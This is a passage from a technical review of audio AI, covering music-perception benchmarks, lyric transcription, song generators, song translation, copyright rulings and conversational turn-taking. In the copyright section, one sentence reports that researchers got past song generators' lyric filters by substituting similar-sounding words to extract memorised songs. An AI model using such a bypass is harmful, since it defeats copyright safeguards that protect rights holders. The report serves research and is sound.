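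Qwen can list the notes of a sequence but usually can't give the interval between two of them, which only requires subtracting one note number from the other. So part of its problem is using the notes it has identified, but with chords it also misses most of the notes. Specialised software isn't better at everything, though. Qwen beat both programs at following one voice in four-part Bach chorales, with 46.4% against 27.3% for Basic Pitch.

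### Where experts disagree

Some musical questions have more than one defensible answer. The notes C, E, G and A can form a C chord with an added A or an A minor chord with an added G, depending on the bass and what comes next. Two people can tap along to the same song at 70 and 140 beats a minute without either being wrong, and "Twinkle" works equally well counted in twos or fours. Longer descriptions can vary even more. *Music Flamingo* (Ghosh, Goel et al., 2025) argues that a piece of music has a range of valid captions.

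Trained listeners do not always match a benchmark's answer key. In *The MUSE Benchmark* (Carone, Roman and Ripollés, 2025), six people with extensive musical training chose the intended meter (groups of three, four or five beats) 73.3% of the time and told major from minor chords 83.3% of the time. The chord errors are probably mistakes, since an isolated chord is either major or minor. The meter errors could include real disagreement, but a benchmark with one correct answer per clip counts disagreements as wrong too.

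People also disagree about sung words. *Jam-ALT* (2023), a lyrics benchmark, revised existing human transcripts to follow the music industry's guidelines. Scored against the revised version, the older transcripts had a word error rate of 11.1% overall and about 14% for English and Spanish. Some of these differences are corrected mistakes, but a system's error rate on songs depends partly on which transcript it is scored against.

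### What goes wrong when people sing

*More than words* (Kruspe, 2024) lists large changes in pitch, varied vocal styles and background music as the main difficulties for speech recognisers. Singers also stretch vowels, sometimes for several seconds, so the consonants that distinguish one word from another take up a much smaller share of the sound than in speech.

In speech, pitch helps to mark questions and emphasis, and in languages such as Mandarin it distinguishes words. In a song, the melody sets the pitch instead. High notes also make vowels harder to identify. Listeners recognise a vowel by which frequencies the mouth amplifies, mostly between about 300 and 2,500 hertz, but the voice has energy only at multiples of its pitch, called harmonics. A man speaking at 110 hertz has 20 harmonics in that range, while a soprano singing at 880 hertz has two. An early system described in *Transcribing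 Lyrics From Commercial Song Audio* (2018) transcribed the start of one line correctly, then got everything wrong when the melody rose and a second voice joined in.

Lyric transcription systems still confuse words that sound alike. *Automatic Lyric Transcription for Greek Songs* (2026) sorted 200 errors from its best model, a version of Whisper trained further on singing. In about a quarter of them, the model wrote a similar-sounding word with a different meaning, such as *chríma* ("money") for *kríma* ("pity"). In another 12%, it dropped or added a short grammatical word.

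Whisper's standard software can wrongly flag a correctly transcribed chorus as an error. The model predicts each word partly from the words before it and can get stuck repeating a phrase, so the software treats very repetitive text as a likely error and tries the passage again.

Recognisers can also invent text, especially where nobody is singing. On Japanese pop songs, *IdolSongsJp Corpus* (2025) found that Whisper tended to add characters, while another recogniser tended to leave them out. Invented text may not be the main problem, though. In *Exploiting Music Source Separation for Automatic Lyrics Transcription with Whisper* (2025), it accounted for only a small part of Whisper's word error rate on Jam-ALT.

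Removing the accompaniment helps Whisper less than one might expect, so for short passages, at least, the singing itself seems to be the greater difficulty. The same study found that Whisper's error rate on Jam-ALT hardly changed when software first isolated the vocals, and the Japanese results were similar. In the original Jam-ALT tests, isolating the vocals usually made Whisper's transcripts worse, often because it then wrote in the wrong language. Isolated vocals did work better for the Greek songs, but the researchers still concluded that leftover accompaniment wasn't the main cause of errors.

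The *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) allows a comparison between speech and songs for the same recognisers. The figures are error rates in percent, counting words for English and characters for Chinese:

| Material | Qwen3-ASR | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o-Transcribe | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, clean read speech | 1.6 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| English, whole songs | 14.6 | 12.2 | 30.7 | no usable result |
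| Mandarin, speech | 2.7 | 11.6 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| Mandarin, singing only | 6.0 | 20.9 | 16.8 | 13.6 |
| Chinese, whole songs | 13.9 | 18.7 | 34.9 | no usable result |

Qwen3-ASR's error rate on whole English songs was about nine times its rate on clean read speech, but less than twice its 8.5% rate on more varied English recordings. The songs come from the Qwen team's unpublished test set, and each was transcribed as a single long recording, so length contributes to the gap as well as the music. The team also trained the model to return an empty transcript when a recording has no recognisable speech, which directly addresses the problem of invented text.

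A model can learn to transcribe a song's melody without losing much accuracy on the lyrics. *VocalParse* (2026) describes a model that transcribes both together. Its error rate for lyrics on Opencpop, a set of Chinese songs, was 3.8%, compared with 3.1% for Qwen3-ASR.

### Training a model on music

In November 2025, Nvidia and the University of Maryland presented Music Flamingo, an audio language model meant to handle all these tasks. Ghosh and colleagues blame earlier models' weakness mainly on the data used for those models, which consisted largely of short instrumental clips with vague captions.

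The dataset draws on about 3 million full-length songs from many cultures. Existing music models wrote short captions for 30-second segments, and specialised programs estimated the beat, key, chords and lyrics. A language model used these outputs to write captions averaging about 450 words, along with questions and answers. Another model then filtered out poor ones, leaving about 5.2 million examples.

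The team also rewrote older questions that were too easy to guess. One asked for a track's genre and offered jazz, classical, rock and spoken word. "Spoken word" is the odd one out, so the new version adds options similar to it, such as a podcast introduction and an audiobook.

Training started from Audio Flamingo 3, an earlier Nvidia model, and had four main stages:

1. The team trained it on more speech, including several languages and overlapping voices, to prepare it for singing.
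2. They trained it on the music data. They also tripled the length of input it could handle and attached a time in seconds to each piece of audio, so that it could follow tempo and chord changes.
3. It learned from about 176,000 examples of step-by-step musical reasoning, which a language model had written.
4. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote five answers to each question, and training favoured the ones that scored best. For captions, the score depended on how many details, such as key and tempo, matched a reference.

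The references ultimately come from software, so the last stage also rewards the model for repeating the software's mistakes.

On MuChoMusic, a multiple-choice test, Music Flamingo scored 74.6%, against 52.1% for Qwen3-Omni, the best earlier model in the comparison. Its lead on the music part of MMAU-Pro was much smaller, at 65.6% against 64.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On questions about music videos, it scored below Audio Flamingo 3, with 73.6% against 76.7%. Human judges gave its captions 8.3 out of 10, compared with 6.5 for Audio Flamingo 3.

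Music Flamingo is clearly not the best tool for transcribing lyrics, although it did much better than two other general audio models. On Opencpop, its error rate was 12.9%, while GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Omni were both above 50%. The Qwen3-ASR report gives lower error rates on the same dataset for Whisper (9.5%) and OpenAI's dedicated transcription model (7.9%), though it may not have scored the output in the same way as the Music Flamingo paper.

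### Comparing models with human listeners

For *The MUSE Benchmark*, Carone and colleagues composed and recorded short pieces for ten listening tasks, with 20 questions each. They gave the same instructions and examples to 200 people and to most of the models. These are some of the results, as percentages correct:

| Task | Guessing | All listeners | Six musicians | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-Omni |
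|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the melody rise, fall or turn? | 25 | 70.3 | 95.0 | 96.7 | 23.3 |
| Is it the same melody in another key? | 50 | 92.9 | 100 | 81.4 | 51.7 |
| Are two rhythms the same? | 50 | 92.9 | 100 | 96.7 | 56.7 |
| Does the key change? | 50 | 64.6 | 91.7 | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Is the chord major or minor? | 50 | 66.8 | 83.3 | 58.3 | 51.7 |
| Are the beats in threes, fours or fives? | 33 | 43.9 | 73.3 | 46.7 | 33.3 |

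Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the average listener on eight of the ten tasks, but musicians outscored Gemini on seven. Transposition, which most people can handle without training, was one of the two tasks where Gemini lost to average listeners. With only six musicians and 20 questions per task, small differences mean little, but the small sample is unlikely to explain Qwen's near-chance scores on several tasks.

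Asking Gemini to reason step by step raised its transposition score to 98.3% but lowered its rhythm score to 88.3%. Its written reasoning also didn't reliably show what it had detected in the audio. When asked which of two rhythms had more notes off the beat, it answered correctly 37 times but counted those notes correctly in only four of those answers.

### Hearing relations or reciting facts

A model that recognises a recording as blues can predict from the genre alone that it has a guitar, beats in groups of four and a twelve-bar chord pattern, and it will often be right. A test can show whether a model detects how the notes and instruments relate only if the model can't pass it with such predictions.

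*Don't CLAP* (Cheng and Lerch, 2026) tested models on 400 ten-second recordings, each with a caption about two instruments. A second version of each caption swapped one property between the instruments, so "a distorted guitar and a clean piano" became "a clean guitar and a distorted piano". Other pairs swapped which instrument had the melody or which came in first. Both captions contain the same words, so a model has to connect each property with the right instrument. Four CLAP-type models averaged between 0.43 and 0.52, where guessing gives 0.5.

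Qwen2-Audio did better, but most of its score was available without listening:

| Property | Captions only | With audio |
|---|---|---|
| Timbre | 0.682 | 0.639 |
| Melody or accompaniment | 0.679 | 0.720 |
| Order of entry | 0.573 | 0.690 |
| All | 0.644 | 0.681 |

Distorted guitars are more common than distorted pianos, so a model can often pick the right caption from the text alone. This text prior explains most of the score, but the model still got some information from the recording, despite the drop on timbre. Its timbre answers with audio had almost nothing in common with its guesses from the text, and when those guesses were wrong, it still chose correctly 62% of the time. The two columns also come from different questions, since the model chose between two captions without audio but judged one caption at a time with it.

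Cheng and Lerch then completely removed the prior for the order in which instruments enter. They made 300 pairs of mixes from separate instrument tracks, changing the order within each pair so that, for example, the guitar came in first in one mix and second in the other. Each caption was right for only one mix in the pair. All five models scored between 0.50 and 0.54. This is strong evidence that these five models can't reliably tell which instrument enters first, but the only audio language model among them, Qwen2-Audio, dates from 2024.

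Paired recordings gave a similar result for newer models. *Derivation Depth Exposes Reasoning Failures in Tool-Augmented Music Analysis* (Rajesh, T V and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on pairs of short synthetic piano pieces, in which one piece changed to a major key and the other to a minor key. A model earned a point only if it got both right, so random guessing would score 25%. All five models scored below that, and Music Flamingo scored 0%, the same as a model that always gives one answer. Yet Music Flamingo correctly named the key of 62% of real guitar recordings, where guessing gives about 4%. It can evidently identify a key from sound, but that ability didn't carry over to key changes in the synthetic piano music. When given a wrong key along with the guitar recording, it repeated the wrong key every time.

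Another approach is to give a model the same music as audio and as a list of notes. In *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Core Music Perception Tasks*, Carone, Ripollés and Roman (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify four types of chord. Given the written notes, it was right at least 98% of the time when it answered directly or reasoned in steps. Given audio, its accuracy never exceeded 52%, so the difficulty was in recognizing the notes by sound rather than in music theory.

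A model can correctly identify one recording as a transposition of another without working out the melody. In one example, Gemini had to write down a melody played in two keys. It wrote the wrong tune both times, with falling notes where the real melody rose, but its two versions were exactly four semitones apart, as the recordings were.

Familiar song titles can also influence a model's answer. *Psychophysics of Duration Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Abbood, Fu and Collier, 2026) tested 21 models on eight famous tunes played as plain tones. Given a list of titles but no recorded examples, no model recognised more than three tunes. With labelled recordings for comparison, seven models did well enough to continue to further tests, but several of them answered "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" too often when the notes were very slow. That tune was also the most common of the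 eight in a sample of YouTube uploads. Replacing the titles with codes such as "D4" raised the models' average accuracy at the best speed from about 50% to over 60%.

The speed at which the models recognised tunes best also depended on the speed of the examples. In a 1991 study, people typically recognised the same tunes when the notes lasted from 0.16 to 1.28 seconds. Unlike the other models, Gemini 3.1 Pro still got about 80% right with much longer notes. But the examples and the test tunes used the same pitches, so it could have matched individual notes instead of the intervals between them.

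*PitchBench* found similar shortcuts with single notes. When asked for a frequency, Gemini 3 Flash gave A4, the standard tuning note, in 78% of its answers that fell within the tested range. Audio Flamingo Next identified 59.5% of four-second notes but only 19.0% of one-second notes. Its training data included a collection of four-second notes.

A fair test with "Twinkle" could use two recordings that differ by one semitone in the accompaniment, with an F♯ major chord (F♯, A♯, C♯) in one and an F♯ minor chord (F♯, A, C♯) in the other. The model would have to identify each chord as major or minor. The title, genre, instrument and tempo are the same in both, so a model that relies on general information about nursery rhymes will give the same answer twice and get one wrong. A model that gets both recordings right in many such pairs, across different keys and instruments, is probably detecting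 the interval from the audio.

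## Generating sound effects, music and singing

The text given to a speech synthesiser settles most of the decisions about its output. For example, "Did you turn off the oven?" determines which speech sounds to produce, in what order and roughly for how long. The synthesiser still has to select a voice, an intonation and the exact timing, but a listener can check the result against the text word by word.

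A prompt such as "rain on a tin roof" determines much less. It leaves open how hard the rain falls, how big the roof is, how far away the microphone is and when each drop lands. "A slow waltz" specifies a rough tempo and three beats to the bar, but leaves open the key, tune, chords and instruments. At 90 beats a minute, 30 seconds contains 45 beats. With one melody note per beat and seven notes to choose from, there are 7⁴⁵, or about 10³⁸, possible melodies. Most would be dull, but a huge number would make acceptable waltzes.

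### Why an average of good answers sounds bad

As the choice between a C and an E showed earlier, a generator trained to minimise its average error ends up between the good answers. For a prompt c and recordings x that fit it, the output y with the smallest expected squared error is their mean:

argmin_y E[‖x − y‖² | c] = E[x | c].

Averaging many good recordings usually produces a bad one. If you average the waveforms of 100 separate recordings of rain, the peaks and troughs mostly cancel, and the result has about a hundredth of the power of a single recording, or 20 decibels less. The energies in a spectrogram can't cancel, but averaging them blurs drops that land at different times into a steady hiss. Averaging the spectrograms of different waltzes likewise blurs all their notes together.

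Speech synthesisers can average over possible outputs to some extent because recordings of the same sentence are far more alike than recordings that fit the same description of rain or music. The result is usually a slightly muffled voice whose words are still clear. A generator for rain or music has to produce one of the many possible outputs instead of an average of them.

### Predicting tokens

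A token model makes this choice in small steps. Like a language model writing text, it gives each possible next codec token a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities:

p(z₁, …, z_n | c) = ∏ p(z_i | z₁, …, z_(i−1), c).

When the C and the E are both possible, the model picks a token that leads to one of them. Later tokens depend on that choice, so the rest of the phrase can fit it.

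Google's AudioLM generated semantic tokens first and acoustic tokens afterwards. MusicLM, which Google presented in early 2023, added text prompts. Modrzejewski and colleagues describe how it works:

1. A network that learned from 44 million recordings to match music with text turns the prompt into a vector.
2. A language model uses the vector to predict semantic tokens, which carry the long-range structure.
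3. Another model predicts coarse acoustic tokens from the semantic ones.
4. A third model adds fine acoustic tokens, and the codec's decoder turns them all into sound.

Meta's MusicGen replaced the three language models with one. Because each token in a frame corrects the ones before it, a model that picked all four at the same moment could choose tokens that don't belong together. MusicGen therefore starts each codebook one step later than the previous one. With three codebooks and four frames, the schedule looks like this:

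| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codebook 1 | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | – | – |
| Codebook 2 | – | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | – |
| Codebook 3 | – | – | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |

Whenever the model picks a correction, it already has the earlier tokens for that frame. Generating N frames with Q codebooks takes N + Q − 1 steps instead of N · Q, or 6 instead of 12 in the example.

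MusicGen can also take a tune as input. Software measures how much energy each frame of a reference recording has in each of the twelve notes of the octave, and the model uses these measurements to guide the melody. The recording provides some of the musical detail that a text prompt doesn't specify.

### Removing noise from a whole clip

The main alternative works on continuous vectors and shapes the whole clip at once. In flow matching, h stands for the vectors of a real clip and ε for random noise of the same size. Training mixes the two,

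y_t = (1 − t) · ε + t · h,

where t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean clip). A network v learns to predict the direction from the noise to the clip by minimising

E‖v(y_t, t, c) − (h − ε)‖².

To generate a new clip, the software starts from fresh noise and repeatedly moves a short way in the predicted direction until t reaches 1. Diffusion models usually learn to predict the noise instead of the direction, but generate sound in much the same way.

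The network is again trained with a squared error, so it predicts an average of the clips that could have produced the current mixture. As the noise disappears, fewer and fewer clips could have produced that mixture, so the result is not another useless average.

A case with a single number shows this. Let −1 stand for the note C and +1 for E, and let both be equally good. With standard Gaussian noise, the best estimate of the clean value is

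E[h | y_t] = tanh(t · y_t / (1 − t)²).

If the noise happens to start at 0.5, a perfectly trained model takes this path:

| t | Current value | Best estimate of the clean value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The value first drifts towards 0, which is neither note, and then moves to E. If it had started at −0.5, it would have ended at C. The random starting noise therefore determines which note the model produces, and the model never has to output their average.

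Developers usually strengthen the effect of the prompt with a technique called guidance. The network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and the software exaggerates the difference:

v_guided = v(without) + w · (v(with) − v(without)), with w > 1.

A larger w brings the output closer to the prompt but makes it less varied.

A token model needs more steps to generate a longer clip, while a diffusion model can use the same number of steps for any length. Each diffusion step takes more computation when the clip is longer. A 2024 version of Stable Audio, a music generator from Stability AI, used diffusion to produce tracks of up to 4 minutes 45 seconds. Modrzejewski and colleagues found only one study that compared the two approaches with the same data and architecture, and neither was better overall.

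Both methods also work for sound effects. AudioLDM 2, for example, uses one kind of continuous representation for speech, sound effects and music. But timing is awkward to specify in text. Sketch2Sound lets users imitate a sound with their voice or draw curves for it, so someone who wants a burst of rain followed by a lull can imitate that pattern aloud.

### Planning a song and then rendering it

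A song has to hold together for several minutes. Every ten seconds can sound fine while the key drifts or the chorus never comes back. Many recent systems therefore use one model, the planner, to write a plan π, and another, the renderer, to turn it into sound:

p(x | c) = Σ_π p(π | c) · p(x | π, c).

The plan can be a sequence of semantic tokens, a melody or a musical score. Qwen-Music writes the vocal melody before it generates the song. YuE2, released in September 2026, writes semantic tokens and an editable score, then renders them as 48 kHz stereo sound.

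This division creates a new source of errors. The renderer is trained on clean plans taken from real songs, but in use it gets the planner's own plans, which contain mistakes that were absent from its training data. One group now trains its renderer on imperfect plans for this reason.

### HeartMuLa step by step

*HeartMuLa* (2026) describes an open song generator that Modrzejewski and colleagues list among the token models. It doesn't generate a separate plan for the whole song, but it divides the work in a similar way, with a large network for the coarse content and smaller ones for the detail.

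1. The user supplies lyrics with markers such as "verse" and "chorus", and so writes part of the plan. The user can add tags for things like genre and mood, and a ten-second reference clip. The developers represent that clip with vectors in which they found no information about the singer's timbre, because they did not want to release a model that copies voices.
2. A network with 3 billion parameters predicts the first token of the next frame.
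3. A network a tenth of that size predicts the frame's other seven tokens.
4. When the song is complete, a flow-matching decoder turns the tokens into continuous vectors in ten steps, and a final decoder turns those into a 48 kHz waveform.

If a_(l,k) is token k of frame l, steps 2 and 3 amount to

p(a_l | past) = p(a_(l,0) | past) · ∏_(k=1…7) p(a_(l,k) | past, a_(l,0), …, a_(l,k−1)).

The codec uses only 12.5 frames a second. A six-minute song, the longest the model supports, has 36,000 tokens, but the large network takes one step per frame, or 4,500 steps. At MusicGen's 50 frames a second, it would take 18,000.

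The developers trained the model on 30-second segments, then on 100,000 hours of music that included full songs, and then on the best 15,000 hours. In the last stage, the model generated four versions for each prompt. Automatic measures of style, pronunciation and sound quality picked a better version A⁺ and a worse one A⁻, and training minimised

−log σ(β · [log(p(A⁺)/p_ref(A⁺)) − log(p(A⁻)/p_ref(A⁻))]),

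where p_ref is the model before this stage, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how far the new model may move from the old one. This makes the better version more likely relative to the worse one. The share of wrong speech sounds in English songs fell from 18.3% after the full-song stage to 10.1% after the selected data and 6.9% after the preference stage.

These are the error rates for five systems, in percent (lower is better):

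| System | English | Chinese | Japanese | Korean | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeartMuLa | 9 | 12 | 20 | 16 | 13 |
| MiniMax Music 2.0 (closed) | 13 | 19 | 24 | 40 | 12 |
| Suno v5 (closed) | 13 | 23 | 35 | 38 | 15 |
| ACE-Step (open) | 21 | 24 | 33 | 38 | 21 |
| YuE (open) | 65 | 50 | 62 | 56 | – |

*HeartMuLa* claims the lowest error rate in every language, but MiniMax is slightly ahead in Spanish. The lead in English is also uncertain, because the model's error rate varied between 7.8% and 13.5% when the developers ran it with different speed settings, which shouldn't affect pronunciation. The lead in Korean is probably too large to be due to this kind of variation. The developers also measured errors with their own lyric recogniser, which they had used to filter the training data, so the test may favour their model.

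Listeners preferred Suno to HeartMuLa in HeartMuLa's own listening test, which doesn't support the abstract's description of the system as "Suno-level". Nine listeners rated 20 songs from each system without knowing which system had made them. Suno v4.5, already an older version, averaged 76.1, HeartMuLa 69.9, ACE-Step 66.7 and YuE 57.9. HeartMuLa was clearly the best of the open models tested, and it pronounces lyrics very well.

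### What song generators do well

The best current systems can turn lyrics and a description of the style into a finished-sounding stereo song several minutes long. The words are mostly clear, the singer fits the accompaniment, and the verses and choruses are recognisable. Some open models generate a song in less time than it takes to play. One of these, ACE-Step 1.5, can generate up to ten minutes of music. Qwen-Music reports that its model matched the strongest closed systems in blind tests with experts.

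Much of the work on generating singing went into making the voice and accompaniment fit together. SingSong, an early Google system, took a recording of someone singing and generated only the instruments. YuE predicts separate tokens for the voice and the accompaniment, so the same tokens don't have to encode both the words and the drums. For systems that generate the full mix at once, the hard part is timing each syllable correctly.

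Preference training has helped with errors that listeners notice easily but developers find hard to define, such as unstable voices and weak melodies. Modrzejewski and colleagues tabulate 25 song generators from 2025 and 2026, of which 11 use it. Preference training can also make the songs more alike. Long-range structure doesn't yet have an accepted measure that distinguishes a coherent song from one that only sounds plausible from moment to moment.

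### Editing a recording and playing along

An editor can change one word in a translated sentence and synthesise it again. A request like "change the piano to a guitar but keep the tune" is harder because the tune and the sound of the instrument are mixed in the same waveform.

One way to edit a recording is to train a model on examples that each contain a recording, an instruction and the edited result. Another, called inversion, is to run a diffusion or flow model backwards to find the noise that would have produced the recording, then generate again from that noise with a new prompt. Small errors build up during the backward run, so the new version can lose details that should have stayed. A model that fills in hidden stretches is enough for replacing a short passage, because the rest of the recording doesn't change. Nobody has compared all the main editing methods under the same conditions.

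Playing along with a musician adds a time limit. Generating a minute of music in ten seconds is fast, but useless to a guitarist if the first sound arrives after those ten seconds. For a system that works in chunks,

delay ≥ φ + computation time,

where φ is how far past the start of its own chunk the system listens before it begins. A positive φ gives it more to go on but makes it late. A negative φ forces it to predict what the musician will play.

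Google's Magenta RealTime generates music in two-second chunks, so a new instruction may take two seconds or more to have an effect. That is fine for changing the mood of a piece but too slow for accompanying a musician, because two seconds is four beats at 120 beats a minute. LiveBand, which accompanies a musician's live audio, predicts only about 93 milliseconds ahead. Researchers have also found that rewarding a model for fitting in with the other player made it drift towards repetitive parts that were safe but boring. Adding a second network trained to recognise real music reduced the problem.

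### Translating a song

Song translation combines both problems. The words have a meaning to preserve, as in speech translation, but they also have to fit a melody that already exists. The opening of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" has seven notes per line:

| | First line | Second line | Syllables |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Twinkle, twinkle, little star | How I wonder what you are | 7 + 7 |
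| Close Spanish translation | Brilla, brilla, pequeña estrella | Cómo me pregunto lo que eres | 9 + 9 |
| A version people sing | Estrellita, ¿dónde estás? | Me pregunto qué serás | 7 + 7 |

The close translation keeps the meaning, but its lines don't rhyme and each has two syllables too many. A singer could split some notes to fit the extra syllables in, but the unstressed last syllable of "estrella" would still fall on the melody's long final note.

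The Spanish version people sing has one syllable per note, stresses on strong beats, a rhyme, and an open "a" for the long notes. To fit these in, it replaces the twinkling with a question about where the star is. Of the two Spanish versions, only this one works as a song, but an automatic score for translation quality would probably penalise it.

The translation scholar Peter Low compares translating a song for singing to a pentathlon, with singability, sense, naturalness, rhythm and rhyme as the five events. The translator aims for the best total and may therefore accept a small loss of meaning for a large gain in rhythm.

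Researchers have built some of these demands into translation models. In *Songs Across Borders*, Ou, Ma and colleagues (2023) gave an English-to-Chinese model the number of syllables for each line, the rhyme to use and the places where words had to end. The model wrote each line backwards, starting with the rhyme. It met the length and rhyme requirements about 99% of the time and placed about 96% of the required word boundaries. These results show that a model can reliably meet such constraints, but a line that meets them all can still be clumsy to sing.

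Chinese adds another constraint because pitch distinguishes words. If the melody falls where a word's tone should rise, listeners may hear a different word. *Automatic Song Translation for Tonal Languages* (Guo et al., 2022) describes a system that favours words whose tones fit the tune to avoid this.

A complete system would also have to sing the translated lyrics. Song generators can already take the melody of an existing song and produce a new vocal and accompaniment, and they make fewer mistakes in the lyrics when given the exact speech sounds. The remaining difficulty is mostly in choosing the words, because the translator needs the melody to do this and a normal cascade discards the melody in its first step.

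### Training data and copyright

A company can pay people to read sentences aloud for a speech synthesiser, but it can't commission a comparable share of the world's music. Most recorded music also has at least two sets of rights, one in the composition and one in the recording. Modrzejewski and colleagues tabulate 105 music systems. For 43 of them, including HeartMuLa, the only source listed for the training data is undisclosed, in-house or web-collected. Twenty, including MusicGen, use licensed or Creative Commons music. Meta trained MusicGen on about 20,000 hours of licensed recordings, while Qwen-Music was trained on over five million hours from undisclosed sources.

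The legal risk depends partly on memorization, a model's ability to reproduce pieces of its training data. In audio diffusion models, memorization increases as the training set gets smaller. A developer that switches to a small licensed catalogue could therefore get more copying, although from music it has permission to use. Filters offer limited protection. Researchers got around song generators' lyric filters by replacing the lyrics with similar-sounding words, and the models still produced the memorized songs.

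The Munich Regional Court has ruled on memorization twice, both times in cases brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists. In November 2025 the court ruled largely against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT had memorized and could reproduce. *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* (Thyagarajan) reports that users who typed simple prompts were not liable for the output.

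On July 31, 2026, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely against Suno over six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, relatively simple prompts could reproduce them. The court treated the memorized songs as copies inside the model and held that the European exception for text and data mining didn't cover them. It also applied US law to the copies Suno made in the United States for training and rejected the company's fair-use defence. According to the law firm CMS, Suno had obtained works by stream-ripping (saving music from streaming services) and must pay damages.

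PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the order also requires Suno to stop storing the six works in the model's parameters and to stop offering that model in Germany. Filtering the model's output would not be enough to comply, because the memorized songs would still be in the parameters. Neither judgment is final, and both concern particular works and models, so they don't make all training on copyrighted music illegal.

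Record companies have made licensing deals with AI music companies while lawsuits continue. Universal Music settled with Suno's competitor Udio in October 2025, and Warner Music reached agreements with both companies the following month. Suno announced its v6 model on September 9, 2026, with Warner among its partners. Nine days later, companies owned by Universal and Sony sued over 60,202 recordings. An American musicians' union has also sued record companies, alleging that they licensed recordings to Suno and Udio without paying the performers what they owed.

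### Voice assistants that don't sing

Copyright can also limit what a general voice model does. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, from 2024, lists copyrighted content among the risks of the model's audio output. As quoted by Windows Central at the time, OpenAI built filters to "detect and block outputs containing music" and instructed the model not to sing in the early test version of its voice mode. These restrictions applied to the product, so a refusal to sing did not show that the network was unable to.

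It is unclear whether they still apply. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which covers the voice models that replaced that mode in July, doesn't mention music, singing or copyright. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026), doesn't mention music or singing either, though it does describe preset voices, safeguards against imitating real people and, since July 31, a watermark in supported audio. Finding out whether GPT-Live can sing would require testing it, and a refusal wouldn't show whether the cause was a filter, an instruction or the model itself.

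## Holding a spoken conversation in real time

A song generator can take a minute to finish, but someone talking to a voice assistant will notice a half-second delay. The assistant also has to decide when to speak, wait or stop, often while the user is still talking. A speech translation system that receives finished utterances doesn't have to make these decisions.

### How people take turns

In 2009, Stivers and colleagues timed answers to yes-or-no questions in video recordings of conversations in ten languages. According to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, the average gap was 208 milliseconds, with language averages ranging from 7 in Japanese to 469 in Danish. The researchers also counted nods and audible breaths as the start of an answer, so the silence before the first word was often longer.

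A gap of 200 milliseconds between turns is typical, but other studies give different averages. *Human turn-taking development* cites a study of 24 languages that found an average of only 59 milliseconds. *Expanded transition spaces* reports an average of 750 milliseconds between questions and answers in Garrwa, an Australian Aboriginal language.

The gaps between speakers are too short for a listener to wait for silence and then think of an answer. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, estimate that a listener needs about 200 milliseconds to recognise that someone has stopped, because consonants such as "p" and "t" can contain silences nearly that long. Choosing between two prepared answers takes another 350 milliseconds. The total is 550 milliseconds, but at least 70% of speaker changes happen within 500. Planning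 new words takes even longer, with people needing about 600 milliseconds to start naming an object in a picture and about 1,500 to start describing a simple scene.

Levinson and Torreira conclude that listeners predict what the speaker will say and prepare an answer in advance. In one experiment they describe, researchers measured people's brain activity during a quiz. Some questions about James Bond gave the clue "007" early, and others gave it at the end. Activity linked to planning speech appeared within half a second of the clue, even when much of the question was still to come. *Timing in Conversation* reviews later experiments that also found that people start planning their answer during the other person's turn.

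Intonation helps listeners decide when to start speaking. In a Dutch experiment, people pressed a button when they expected a question to end. The researchers spliced the word "student" from the end of one question into the middle of a longer one. Many people pressed the button at "student", because its pitch and length signalled an ending.

People also talk at the same time, though briefly. In 38 hours of American telephone calls, Levinson and Torreira found that both people were speaking only 3.8% of the time, but 30% of speaker changes involved some overlap. Of the 200 overlaps they examined, 73% included a brief agreement or a backchannel, a short sound such as "mhm" that shows attention without taking the turn. A voice assistant that treats every overlap as an interruption will therefore often stop unnecessarily.

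Silence can also carry meaning. In one call, a man asked whether someone would be in the office on Monday, heard nothing for two seconds, and answered his own question with "Probably not." Gaps of at least 700 milliseconds often come before an unwelcome answer. If people apply the same expectations to machines, a slow assistant may sound reluctant.

### Where a cascade's delay comes from

A voice assistant built as a cascade uses a language model in place of the translator in a translation system. The figures below are illustrative, not measurements. In the first column, each stage waits for the previous one to finish. In the second, each stage passes on partial results, so synthesis can begin after the first few words of the reply.

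| Step | Complete results, ms | Partial results, ms |
|---|---|---|
| Silence needed to decide that the user has finished | 700 | 700 |
| Finishing the transcript | 500 | 100 |
| Writing the reply, or its first words | 1,500 | 300 |
| Synthesising the reply, or its first sounds | 1,000 | 150 |
| Network and playback | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 3,900 | 1,450 |

Passing on partial results saves almost two and a half seconds. But the 700 milliseconds of silence are now nearly half the total, and faster models can't shorten them.

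A cascade can save more time by preparing its answer early, as people do. Suppose the software starts writing a reply after 200 milliseconds of silence, but doesn't play it until the full 700 have passed. The delay becomes

max(700, 200 + 550) + 200 = 950 milliseconds,

where 550 is the combined time for the transcript, the first words and the first sounds. If the user starts talking again, the software throws the reply away, so the saving costs some wasted computation.

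### Cutting people off or answering late

The simplest turn detector waits for a fixed length of silence, but the length of a silence is a poor guide to whether someone has finished. Levinson and Torreira report that pauses within a turn are about 140 milliseconds longer on average than gaps between speakers.

A simple model shows the resulting trade-off. If pauses have an exponential distribution with mean μ, a detector that waits for τ milliseconds will cut into a turn with k pauses with probability

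P = 1 − (1 − e^(−τ/μ))^k.

For an average pause of 500 milliseconds and two pauses per turn, again as an illustration, this gives:

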